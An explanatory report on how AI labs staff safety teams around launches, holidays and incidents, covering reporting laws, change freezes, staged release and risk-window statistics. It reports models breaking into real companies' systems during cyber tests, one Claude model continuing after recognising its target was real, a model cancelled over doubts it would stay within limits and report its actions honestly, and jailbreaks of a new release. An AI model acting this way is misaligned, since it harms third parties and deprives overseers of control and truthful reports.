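Since January 1, 2026, a lab in California has also had legal reasons to keep somebody on duty. The state's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls, according to National Law Review's summary.

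New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, counted from when a developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

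The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), spells out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It gives companies that sign it as little as two days to file a first report, depending on the type of harm.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force | discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
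| New York, RAISE Act | takes effect January 1, 2027 | deciding that an incident has occurred, or having reason to believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | applies to signatories | becoming aware that the company's model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

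These provisions count days or hours and don't exclude weekends or holidays, although general rules on legal deadlines may extend a period that ends on one. New York's law takes effect on a public holiday that falls on a Friday. If a developer has reason to believe at 6 p.m. that day that an incident has occurred, its 72 hours end at 6 p.m. on Monday, and nearly all of that time is a holiday weekend. Under the EU code, a company that learns on a Friday evening that its model helped to disable a power grid has until Sunday evening. California allows 15 days, which is longer than most holidays.

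The amount of work due by the deadline also differs. California's form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A lawyer could complete it with one phone call to an engineer. The first report under the EU code covers much more, including the chain of events that led to the harm, the evidence of the model's involvement, and the company's response, so somebody has to reconstruct those events within the two days. Root-cause analysis can come later, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

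The deadlines are an imperfect argument for steady cover because they start only when the company learns of an incident. If a lab has nobody on duty over a weekend, it may not discover an incident until Monday, and its clock won't start until then. New York's wording makes it harder to delay the clock by putting off a formal decision, but somebody still has to learn the facts. Signatories to the EU code also commit to tracking incidents throughout a model's life, checking sources such as police and media reports, and providing suitable resources for this work. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, the European Commission reasons that the early signs of an incident are often scattered, and that companies can easily lose or overwrite them before they realise what has happened. This is a better argument for steady cover than the deadlines,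 because adding staff after the weekend can't recover records that have already been deleted.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and it can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The month before, two of OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

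The American rules could still change, since a draft federal bill from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). So far, though, the states have been adding rules. Illinois has also enacted incident-reporting requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects serious incidents to become more frequent as models improve. If so, labs will face more reporting deadlines, including more that start on weekends. Even then, meeting the deadlines requires only a few reachable people who can investigate and file a report, so a lab doesn't have to keep its launch-week staff all year.

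### The cost of quiet weeks

One objection is that steady cover at peak level wastes money and skilled people's time. In the invented review team described earlier, two permanent extra reviewers used 104 person-weeks a year, while two temporary ones used 12. At an AI lab, some of the people waiting for alerts would be specialists who could be doing research instead.

Google's rules suggest the reply that people on a rota should have other work to do. Eight engineers who each spend half of a 40-hour week on projects do 160 hours of project work a week. If a lab suspends the projects during a launch, it gains the equivalent of four full-time staff who already know the systems. Most of Google's reliability teams expect a new hire to need three to nine months to be ready for on-call work, according to Google's *On-Call*, so a lab couldn't easily hire four such people for a fortnight.

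Employing the permanent pair of reviewers takes 92 more person-weeks a year than employing the temporary pair, but if half of that extra time goes into useful projects, 46 person-weeks are wasted. Safety staff could use the time to retrain classifiers and write new tests, which should also reduce the number of alerts at the next launch.

A lab can draw on this reserve only for short periods. *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team that had a limit of two incidents per shift but regularly got five for a year. Its engineers had time to stop the immediate damage but not to fix the causes, so the incidents kept coming and some engineers left for quieter teams. A lab that launches models too often for the projects to resume would end up in the same position and need a larger permanent team.

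Google also regards too little work as a danger. Engineers who rarely deal with a live system become overconfident or underconfident, and nobody discovers what they have forgotten until something breaks. Google therefore wants each engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter. With two people on call at a time and week-long shifts, a quarter has 26 shifts, enough for 26 engineers to take one each or 13 to take two. Google supplements real incidents with role-played ones and an annual exercise lasting several days. A steady safety team would need similar practice, because most of its shifts will be uneventful if it is well staffed and the safeguards work.

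The reply works less well for small companies. A team large enough for an on-call rota may not always have enough other work to justify its size, according to an article from the computing association USENIX. The article reports that, as a result, one team at Google often covered several services, sometimes so different that being on call for all of them was a heavy mental burden. A small lab might likewise put jailbreaks, account fraud and the behaviour of unreleased models on a single rota, only to find that the person on duty understands just one of them. It could instead have two related teams back each other up, as some teams at Google do, or add a model's developers to the rota.

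The objection is largely right about the volume of work at a peak. If alerts double from 10 to 20 an hour and each takes 30 minutes, a lab needs at least 11 reviewers to keep up, and in an ordinary week they would be busy only 45% of the time. If alerts rise tenfold, as the share of Claude conversations about elections did in the weeks before the 2026 midterms, the lab needs more than 50 reviewers, when six are normally enough. Few projects could usefully occupy the 45 or more extra people for the rest of the year. The case for steady cover is much stronger for the engineer, the specialist and the decision-maker who must be reachable at any hour, because a lab needs about the same number of them in a quiet week as in a busy one.

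## The case for moving or delaying the risk instead

An AI lab sets the dates of its own launches, which are its most regular risk windows, whereas a hospital can't choose when people have heart attacks and an election office can't put off the vote. If too few people are on duty in the last week of December, the lab can launch in mid-January, when its specialists are back, without hiring anybody.

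Suppose, using the invented figures from the earlier explanation of Little's law, that a lab can launch either in a holiday week or in the week after. If it launches in the holiday week, it has nine dangerous events open at a time for seven days and then one for seven days, a total of 70 event-days. If it waits, it has three open at a time for both weeks, first because of the holiday and then because of the launch, a total of 42 event-days. Waiting a week would therefore reduce exposure by 40%. To get the same reduction with extra staff and still launch in the holiday week, the lab would have to cut its response time that week from six hours to three hours and 20 minutes.

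Delay also helps with the jobs that are hardest to fill at short notice. A lab with one biologist probably can't find another to cover a two-week absence, but it can delay the launch until the biologist returns.

### How a lab holds a change back

The bluntest method is a change freeze. Online shops and banks commonly stop releasing software before their busiest or most thinly staffed weeks, because changes to working systems often cause failures. A lab that wanted a freeze over New Year would pick the dates, say December 18 to January 4, and list what the freeze covers, since a new tool or a wider group of users can cause as much trouble as a new model. It would also name somebody who may approve emergency fixes. The last launch has to come well before the freeze begins, because a model released on December 17 would still draw new users and attackers during the holiday.

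Staged release spreads a launch over time. Suppose a new model has a flaw that causes harm once in 100,000 conversations, and staff need a day to fix it after the first case. At 10 million conversations a day, the flaw would cause harm about 100 times before the fix. If the lab started with 1% of that traffic, the flaw would probably cause harm once or twice.

The lab can also limit each stage of a release to what its reviewers can handle. A full release that doubled alerts to 20 an hour would overwhelm the hypothetical team of six. Releasing to a tenth of users would add only one alert an hour, raising the mean wait from 18 minutes to about 47. The strain would be noticeable, but the lab could add a reviewer or retrain its classifiers before letting more people in. This works only if early users behave like later ones. Trusted business customers rarely attack a model the way the public does,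 so a quiet first stage with them is weak evidence that a public stage will be quiet too.

An error budget is the amount of failure a service is allowed before its team halts releases. Google's reliability engineers made the idea popular. If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, it may be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. Developers can release freely until those minutes are used up, and then they release only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

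A lab could set a similar budget for its own response times. If it gets 400 serious alerts a month and promises to respond to 99% of them within 30 minutes, it can be late four times. A fifth late response would delay the next launch, whether the cause was a surge in misuse or a reviewer on leave, and nobody would first have to show that the team was too small. Budgets suit failures that are frequent and individually minor, so a lab couldn't sensibly set one for biological attacks. The method also misses incidents that never triggered an alert, and it gives staff a reason to label fewer alerts serious.

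Labs rely on capability thresholds for the worst dangers, such as a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. They test for these abilities during development, so a pause can begin in any week, including one when the lab had hoped to launch.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI reached one of the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework on August 7, 2026. After testing an upcoming model called Astra, it said "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and OpenAI told the White House that the release would be late. This may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights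 AI scaling risks* (2026).

By then OpenAI had halted some research because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. On August 18 OpenAI explained both responses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of what it stopped was reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table also includes two later decisions.

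| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | the July break-in | OpenAI soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed each kind of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | the break-in and the evidence about Astra | training restarted after two weeks, before August 18 |
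| Part of the work on Astra | the finding of August 7 | work restarted as it moved to more secure systems; GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | a need for better safeguards and more evidence that the model would behave as intended | still on hold on August 18, with no restart date |
| Training of its most capable models | a research model gained limited internet access in September | training restarted on October 1 after 11 days |
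| The October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | poor results in internal safety tests | OpenAI cancelled the launch |

Smaller training runs, tests and work on customer products continued under the August measures, according to Fortune (2026). But Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. It is unclear whether the largest run ever restarted. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the training OpenAI paused in September resumed on October 1, but doesn't mention the run on hold since August. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of that pause.

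In August, OpenAI was short of secure systems and monitoring tools but gave no sign of being short of people. The episode shows that a lab can hold back work until its safety capacity catches up, but it isn't an example of a lab delaying a launch because staff were away.

One of the new rules directly affects staffing. If the monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as an immediate halt, but OpenAI says people do the pausing, so someone still has to answer the page. A system that stopped the activity automatically after 30 minutes unless a person intervened would be safer when no staff are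 available, but false alarms would then stop harmless work.

Governments can also influence launch dates. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes both and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. If a safety team had 30 days' notice of a fixed date, it could rearrange leave and borrow colleagues, but it could not train newcomers in time if they need three to nine months, as Google's do. However, 30 days is the framework's upper limit, and a lab that waits for the government's view has less control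 over whether the launch falls in a well-staffed week.

### Robinson's case against launching so often

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He complained that a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" doesn't take enough care.

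OpenAI usually releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

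If Robinson is right, staged release has a limit that better staffing doesn't remove. It relies on learning from early failures, which works well when the failures are small enough to repair, such as a model that flatters its users, but badly when the first failure could be a successful attack on a power grid.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had held one back that same week, when it dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, 2026). Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its actions accurately (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026).

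Events in 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI slowed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before either model had reached the public. But it halted research in July and training in September only after models had gained access they shouldn't have had, the pattern Robinson described. Robinson also blamed the company's culture more than its rules, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). If so, the effectiveness of a change freeze would depend on the managers who decide on exceptions to it.

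### How many launches leave no quiet weeks

Frequent launches also undermine the other two ways of handling uneven demand. Borrowing staff for a launch works only if other weeks are quiet enough to free them up, and using project time as a reserve works only if the projects can resume afterwards.

If each launch keeps safety staff busy for *w* weeks, and a lab makes *n* evenly spaced launches a year, the number of quiet weeks is

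52 − *nw*,

or none once *nw* reaches 52. Suppose that a launch takes six weeks, three for testing and three for the aftermath. Four launches a year leave 28 quiet weeks, and nine leave none. If the nine fall at random, about 18 quiet weeks remain, but only because staff are handling two or more launches at once in some of the others.

Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years average one every 15 weeks. At that rate, a lab would have about nine quiet weeks after each six-week window, plenty of time for staff to rest and return to their projects.

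The pace in late 2026 was much faster. OpenAI made at least four major releases that year, counting models released together as one: GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra in September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. Three of the four came within 13 weeks, a rate of 12 a year. The longest gap between those three was five to nine weeks. Subtracting three weeks for aftermath and three for testing leaves at most three quiet weeks. OpenAI also opened its election war room in late October.

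The last third of September was especially busy for OpenAI, which launched Sol and Luna, paused training because of the internet access incident, and found the problems that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Its staff had to monitor a new release, handle an incident and test the next model at the same time. It isn't public whether the same people did all three jobs.

The result is sensitive to the assumed six-week window. If a launch keeps staff busy for only three weeks, 12 launches a year still leave 16 quiet weeks. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model may need even less time. Labs could settle how long the window should be by publishing how long their queues and testing schedules take to return to normal. Based on the autumn's figures, though, a lab that kept up OpenAI's pace couldn't safely count on quiet periods and would need a larger permanent team or fewer launches.

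### What a later launch doesn't delay

Postponing a launch delays only some of the risk, because the model already exists. In both of the incidents that led OpenAI to halt work, the models were still in research or testing. A holiday freeze on public releases alone would leave training runs and experiments going with few people watching. To delay that risk too, a lab has to pause training or restrict what models can access, as OpenAI did in August and September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

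Some changes can't wait, either. If users have found a way past a classifier, a freeze that blocks the new classifier leaves the weakness open for the whole holiday. OpenAI found a similar case in other people's software while testing its defences in September. According to BNN Bloomberg, the developers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, had fixed the cause of a serious flaw in their source code in February but hadn't released a new version. They didn't know the flaw was dangerous. For months after the fix was written, attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems.

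Holiday freezes usually exempt urgent fixes, and somebody still has to decide that a fix is urgent, write it, test it and watch its effects. Returning a model to an earlier version also requires people to make that decision, carry it out and check the results. A freeze therefore reduces the work over a holiday but doesn't remove the need for an on-call rota.

A freeze also creates a backlog. Suppose a lab normally makes five changes a week and freezes them for two weeks. In the first week afterwards, it has 15 to release. If it releases them all at once and something breaks, staff have 15 possible causes to check instead of five, and 105 pairs of changes that might have interacted badly instead of 10. The lab can reduce this problem by releasing the backlog gradually. At seven or eight changes a week, it would clear the backlog in about four weeks, so a two-week freeze would affect about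 six weeks of work. Developers may also hurry to finish before the freeze starts, which moves the risk to the days just before the holiday.

### Whether competitors allow it

A lab that delays a release also loses time against its rivals. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, under pressure to stay ahead of competitors, had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. The same month OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework. It had earlier promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

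In 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run, gave up a planned launch, and began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. Evidence that companies have lengthened ordinary testing is harder to find, given the short periods they reported to the Future of Life Institute for outside testing.

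OpenAI's pauses may reflect its own interests more than a willingness to sacrifice them. Joshua Saxe, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, called the company "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest", since nobody wants to train models that keep breaking out of their test environments. On this view, a lab will pause when its own systems are failing, but it won't necessarily wait two weeks for reviewers to return from holiday if nothing has gone wrong yet.

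A delay to fit the rota is also much less disruptive than what OpenAI accepted in August. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring would need computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Even so, GPT-6 Astra came out within about seven weeks of the finding that had slowed it. A lab that can absorb that much disruption can probably move a launch from late December to mid-January. Competition is a better argument against long pauses that one lab makes alone, such as an indefinite hold on its largest training run, than against delaying a launch by a few weeks.

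## Can the dangerous periods be foreseen?

Adding staff before a peak and moving a launch out of a thinly staffed week both assume that a lab knows which weeks are dangerous. One way to test this is to compare how much harm falls in a supposed risk window with how much of the year the window takes up. The window ratio is

*R* = *h*/*t*,

where *h* is the share of all harm that falls in the window and *t* is the share of time it covers. If a fifth of the harm falls in a tenth of the year, *R* is 2. A ratio of 1 tells a planner nothing, because the window is no more dangerous than the average week, and a ratio below 1 means that it is safer.

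*R* can't be more than 1/*t*, because *h* can't be more than 1. A window that covers half the year therefore has an *R* of at most 2, even if all the harm falls inside it. A window can have a high *R* and still contain less than half of the harm. If 30% of the harm falls in 5% of the year, *R* is 6, but a lab that prepares only for that window is unprepared for the other 70%.

### Weekends and holidays

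Some of the best evidence on holidays comes from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) surveyed 1,500 IT and security staff in 10 countries. Among those whose organisations had been targeted by ransomware in the past year, 52% said the attack came on a weekend or holiday. Weekends and about ten public holidays make up 31% of the year, so this is about 1.7 times the share expected if attacks were spread evenly. The figure ranged from 36% in the energy industry (about 1.2 times the expected share) to 60% in IT and telecoms (about 1.9 times). *Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Organizations Spike During Holidays, Weekends* (Asser, 2025) gives a figure of 47% for healthcare.

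Most of these organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their systems for intrusions. Of those that do, 78% cut the centre's staff by half or more on weekends and holidays, and 6% left it empty. The most common reason was to give employees a better work-life balance, but 29% said they hadn't expected an attack.

Semperis sells security products, so it benefits if customers worry about holidays. A bigger problem is that the 52%, as Hengesbaugh describes it in *Thought for the week*, is a share of respondents who had experienced attacks, not a share of attacks. An organisation with two attacks might have answered yes if either came on a weekend or holiday. If both came on random days, the chance of that is 1 − 0.69², or 52%, so the survey could have produced the same figure even if attackers didn't favour weekends and holidays. That would take about two attacks per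 victim, but 1.7 would still be too high if only some victims were attacked more than once.

Semperis also reports that 60% of attacks followed a merger, a stock market listing, a round of layoffs or a similar event, and calls these the times of highest risk. Respondents could evidently name more than one kind of event, since the shares add up to 142%. Calculating the ratio *R* from the 60% requires knowing how much of the year counts as "after" such an event. *R* would be 1.2 if that were half the year and 6 if it were a tenth.

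Companies that investigate break-ins can date an attack from traces on the victim's machines instead of relying on memory. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from the year to October 2025, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Attackers set off 88% of the ransomware outside local business hours, which Sophos defines as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday. Those outside hours make up 70% of the week, so their share of attacks was 1.25 times their share of the time, where the maximum possible is 1.42. There were about three times as many attacks per hour outside business hours as during them.

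Those night and weekend attacks were spread almost evenly across the seven days, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays. Weekends therefore had no more than their share, and the most dangerous hours were on weekday nights. Sophos (2026) recommends round-the-clock monitoring, which the company sells, so it has a commercial interest too, but its data do not support Semperis's emphasis on weekends.

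| Window | Evidence | Share of events | Share of time | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekends and holidays | survey of victims | 52% | 31% | 1.7 |
| Outside business hours | investigated ransomware cases | 88% | 70% | 1.25 |
| Weekday nights | the same cases, assuming an even spread over days | about 63% | 42% | 1.5 |
| Weekends | the same cases, assuming an even spread over days | about 25% | 29% | 0.9 |
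| 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 321 investigated attacks of several kinds, 2023–25 | 37% | 17% | 2.2 |
| Weekends | posts on ransomware groups' websites | 16% | 29% | 0.6 |

The last row comes from *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It* (Paganini, 2026), which describes two years of posts in which ransomware groups named their victims. The groups published 84% of the 16,699 posts from Monday to Friday. However, they can publicise an attack weeks after carrying it out, so the posting dates are weak evidence of when defenders need to be at work.

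Paganini also describes a spike in posts every October, with 611 in 2024 and 1,029 in 2025. The two Octobers made up 8.5% of the period and had 9.8% of the posts. October 2024 was below the overall average of about 700 a month, since posts were increasing over the two years. Planners have to distinguish a seasonal peak from a rising trend, because a trend requires more permanent staff.

Counting attacks may also understate the danger of weekends. TechRadar's *Weekend ransomware attacks might end up being more expensive* describes a 2022 survey by the security company Cybereason, in which more than a third of respondents who had suffered a weekend or holiday attack said they lost more money as a result. To take an invented figure, if weekend attacks did 50% more harm than others, the ratio of 0.9 for attacks would become about 1.2 for harm.

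The best time to prevent harm isn't always when it occurs. In three-quarters of the cases from 2017 to 2019 described in ITPro's *Ransomware attacks most likely to strike after-hours*, attackers set off the ransomware at least three days after the first sign of their activity. If files lock on a Saturday night, the break-in may well have happened by Wednesday, when the full team was at work and could have caught it.

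AI labs should expect only part of this pattern. A ransomware group has reason to attack at night because a defender who notices in time can disconnect machines before the damage spreads. Someone seeking weapon instructions from a chatbot can get an answer within minutes at any hour, and gains little by waiting. A lab with customers on every continent also has users awake at all hours. The timing data apply better to attacks on a lab's own systems, and to long campaigns that a reviewer could interrupt by banning accounts.

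### The Christmas suicide myth

In the United States, the number of suicides per day is usually at or near its lowest in December and highest in spring and summer, so December's window ratio is slightly below 1. Many people nonetheless believe that suicides peak at Christmas, which sounds reasonable because loneliness and family conflict seem likely to be at their worst then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has tracked this myth in newspapers since the 1999 holiday season and has repeatedly found articles that present it as fact.

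A company that moved reviewers of self-harm conversations from May to December would be taking them away from the more dangerous month. But the difference between months is modest, so steady staffing fits the pattern best, and a surge in May would make little sense. Staffing should still be maintained in December because people at risk need help then and holidays can delay it, although this doesn't show that risk peaks in that month.

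### How soon trouble follows a launch

The case for treating launches as dangerous periods is stronger. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after extensive red-teaming by its own staff and outsiders. In sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology, the system handed requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek reported that a person known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed shortly after the release to have bypassed the safeguards, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored it worldwide on July 1, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

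Expert tests suggest that such speed isn't unusual. The AI Security Institute's red team recently got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to provide hacking tips in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in every system it tested and a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

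An expert who needs several hours to break a model's safeguards can still do it on launch day. If safeguards became another 40 times harder to break, seven hours would become 280, or seven working weeks for one person. The first serious jailbreak might then come at any time in the two months after launch, so the launch date would be a less precise guide to when staff will be needed. However, many people attack a popular model at once, which makes the first jailbreak come sooner.

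Use can also rise quickly. After OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week, according to the company. That is about 100 million images a day, any of which might break the rules.

These examples show that trouble can begin within days of a launch, but not what share of a year's harm falls in launch weeks. Outsiders can't work that out without a dated list of incidents. Frequent launches quickly make the window less useful because they lower the ceiling on *R*. With four launches a year and six weeks of extra work around each, the windows cover 46% of the year and *R* can't exceed 2.2. With nine evenly spaced launches, they cover the whole year and *R* is 1 regardless of when the harm occurs.

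A lab that launches 12 times a year would need a narrower window. The first three days after each launch make up about 10% of the year, so the rate of harm on those days could be as high as 10 times the yearly average if nearly all the harm came that early. The lab could check this against its own alert records and, if the rate was high, add staff for a few days after each launch.

### Danger before the launch date

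A capability jump can become dangerous well before a launch, because testers ask the model to use its new skills, such as hacking. They often switch off the safeguards meant for the public version to see what the model can do without them.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude's task in the tests was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional organisation's computers. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic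 and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour, and used stolen credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic initially managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

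In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened in tests that the company regularly runs before releasing a model. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in a follow-up that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Meta disclosed on August 6 that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or finding them in public. Irregular had run those tests too, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies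 were real, and caused no damage.

The labs knew when they were testing their models' hacking skills, so they could treat every such test as a risk window without forecasting anything. A calendar of public launches would be a poor guide to these incidents. Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. A 34-hour run that starts at 9 a.m. on a Friday will still be going on Saturday evening. A lab could put someone on duty for the whole run or start it on a Monday.

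About one run in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search involved a break-in, so even in a correctly predicted dangerous period, nearly every run is harmless, and staff couldn't read them all. Anthropic said that monitoring the tests in real time would have helped, as would checking every route to the internet beforehand. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't been monitoring in real time. The network check would probably have taken less work than monitoring, since it's needed only when somebody sets up or changes a test.

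A newer model can behave less dangerously than an older one. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A lab that expects each new model to need more supervision than the last may therefore misjudge the model's behavior, even if it is right about the model's capabilities.

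The delays in finding these incidents also make a window ratio harder to calculate. Anthropic discovered its first three incidents on July 24, but they go back to April, and the fourth goes back to January. Counting the first three by discovery date could lead a planner to conclude that late July is dangerous. A lab has to use the starting dates, so it must wait months before its figures for any period are reasonably complete.

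### Elections, wars and attacks

Elections are the easiest crises to foresee. After the 2026 midterms, Anthropic reported a roughly tenfold rise in election conversations. That peak is much sharper than any in the ransomware data, but it measures interest rather than harm.

Planners can't know the dates of wars, riots and terrorist attacks in advance, although some give warning, as when troops gather at a border. They can still estimate how often such crises happen. If crises that call for extra staff begin at random twice a year on average, the chance of one beginning in any given month is about 15%, which is too low to justify bringing in extra people for that month. The chance of at least one during the year is 86%. A lab can therefore expect to need a reserve without knowing when, and a budget for two crises would fall short about one year in three.

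### Missed windows and false alarms

A lab that staffs by forecast can miss a dangerous week or bring in staff for a quiet one. How many mistakes of each kind it should accept depends on how bad each kind is. If a lab has five dangerous weeks a year and forecasts ten, three of them correctly, it has seven false alarms and misses two dangerous weeks. The ten forecast weeks contain 60% of the dangerous weeks in 19% of the year, a ratio of 3.1, which is higher than any in the ransomware table.

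Suppose a week of extra staff costs 1 unit, and a dangerous week without them does harm equivalent to *M* units. The yearly total of staffing costs and harm is then 10 + 2*M* under the forecast plan, 5*M* with no extra staff, and 52 with extra staff all year. These totals rest on the generous assumption that the extra staff prevent all the harm in any week they work.

| Plan | *M* = 2 | *M* = 10 | *M* = 50 |
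|---|---|---|---|
| Never add staff | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Add staff in forecast weeks | 14 | 30 | 110 |
| Keep extra staff all year | 52 | 52 | 52 |

The forecast plan is cheapest when *M* is between about 3.3 and 21. Below that range, the harm is too small to justify a surge. Above it, the harm from two missed weeks outweighs the cost of paying for staff all year, even with a fairly good forecast. Surges therefore suit frequent, moderate harms such as spam and election misinformation better than rare catastrophes, where the harm from one missed week could outweigh years of savings.

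The same costs determine how cautious the forecast should be. At *M* = 10, catching one more dangerous week saves 10 units and costs 1 for that week's extra staff, so a lab gains if this adds no more than eight false alarms and breaks even at nine. But false alarms also do harm beyond the extra wages. If managers cancel holidays for peaks that never come, staff may stop taking the warnings seriously, and the weeks from which the lab borrowed people will have had less cover.

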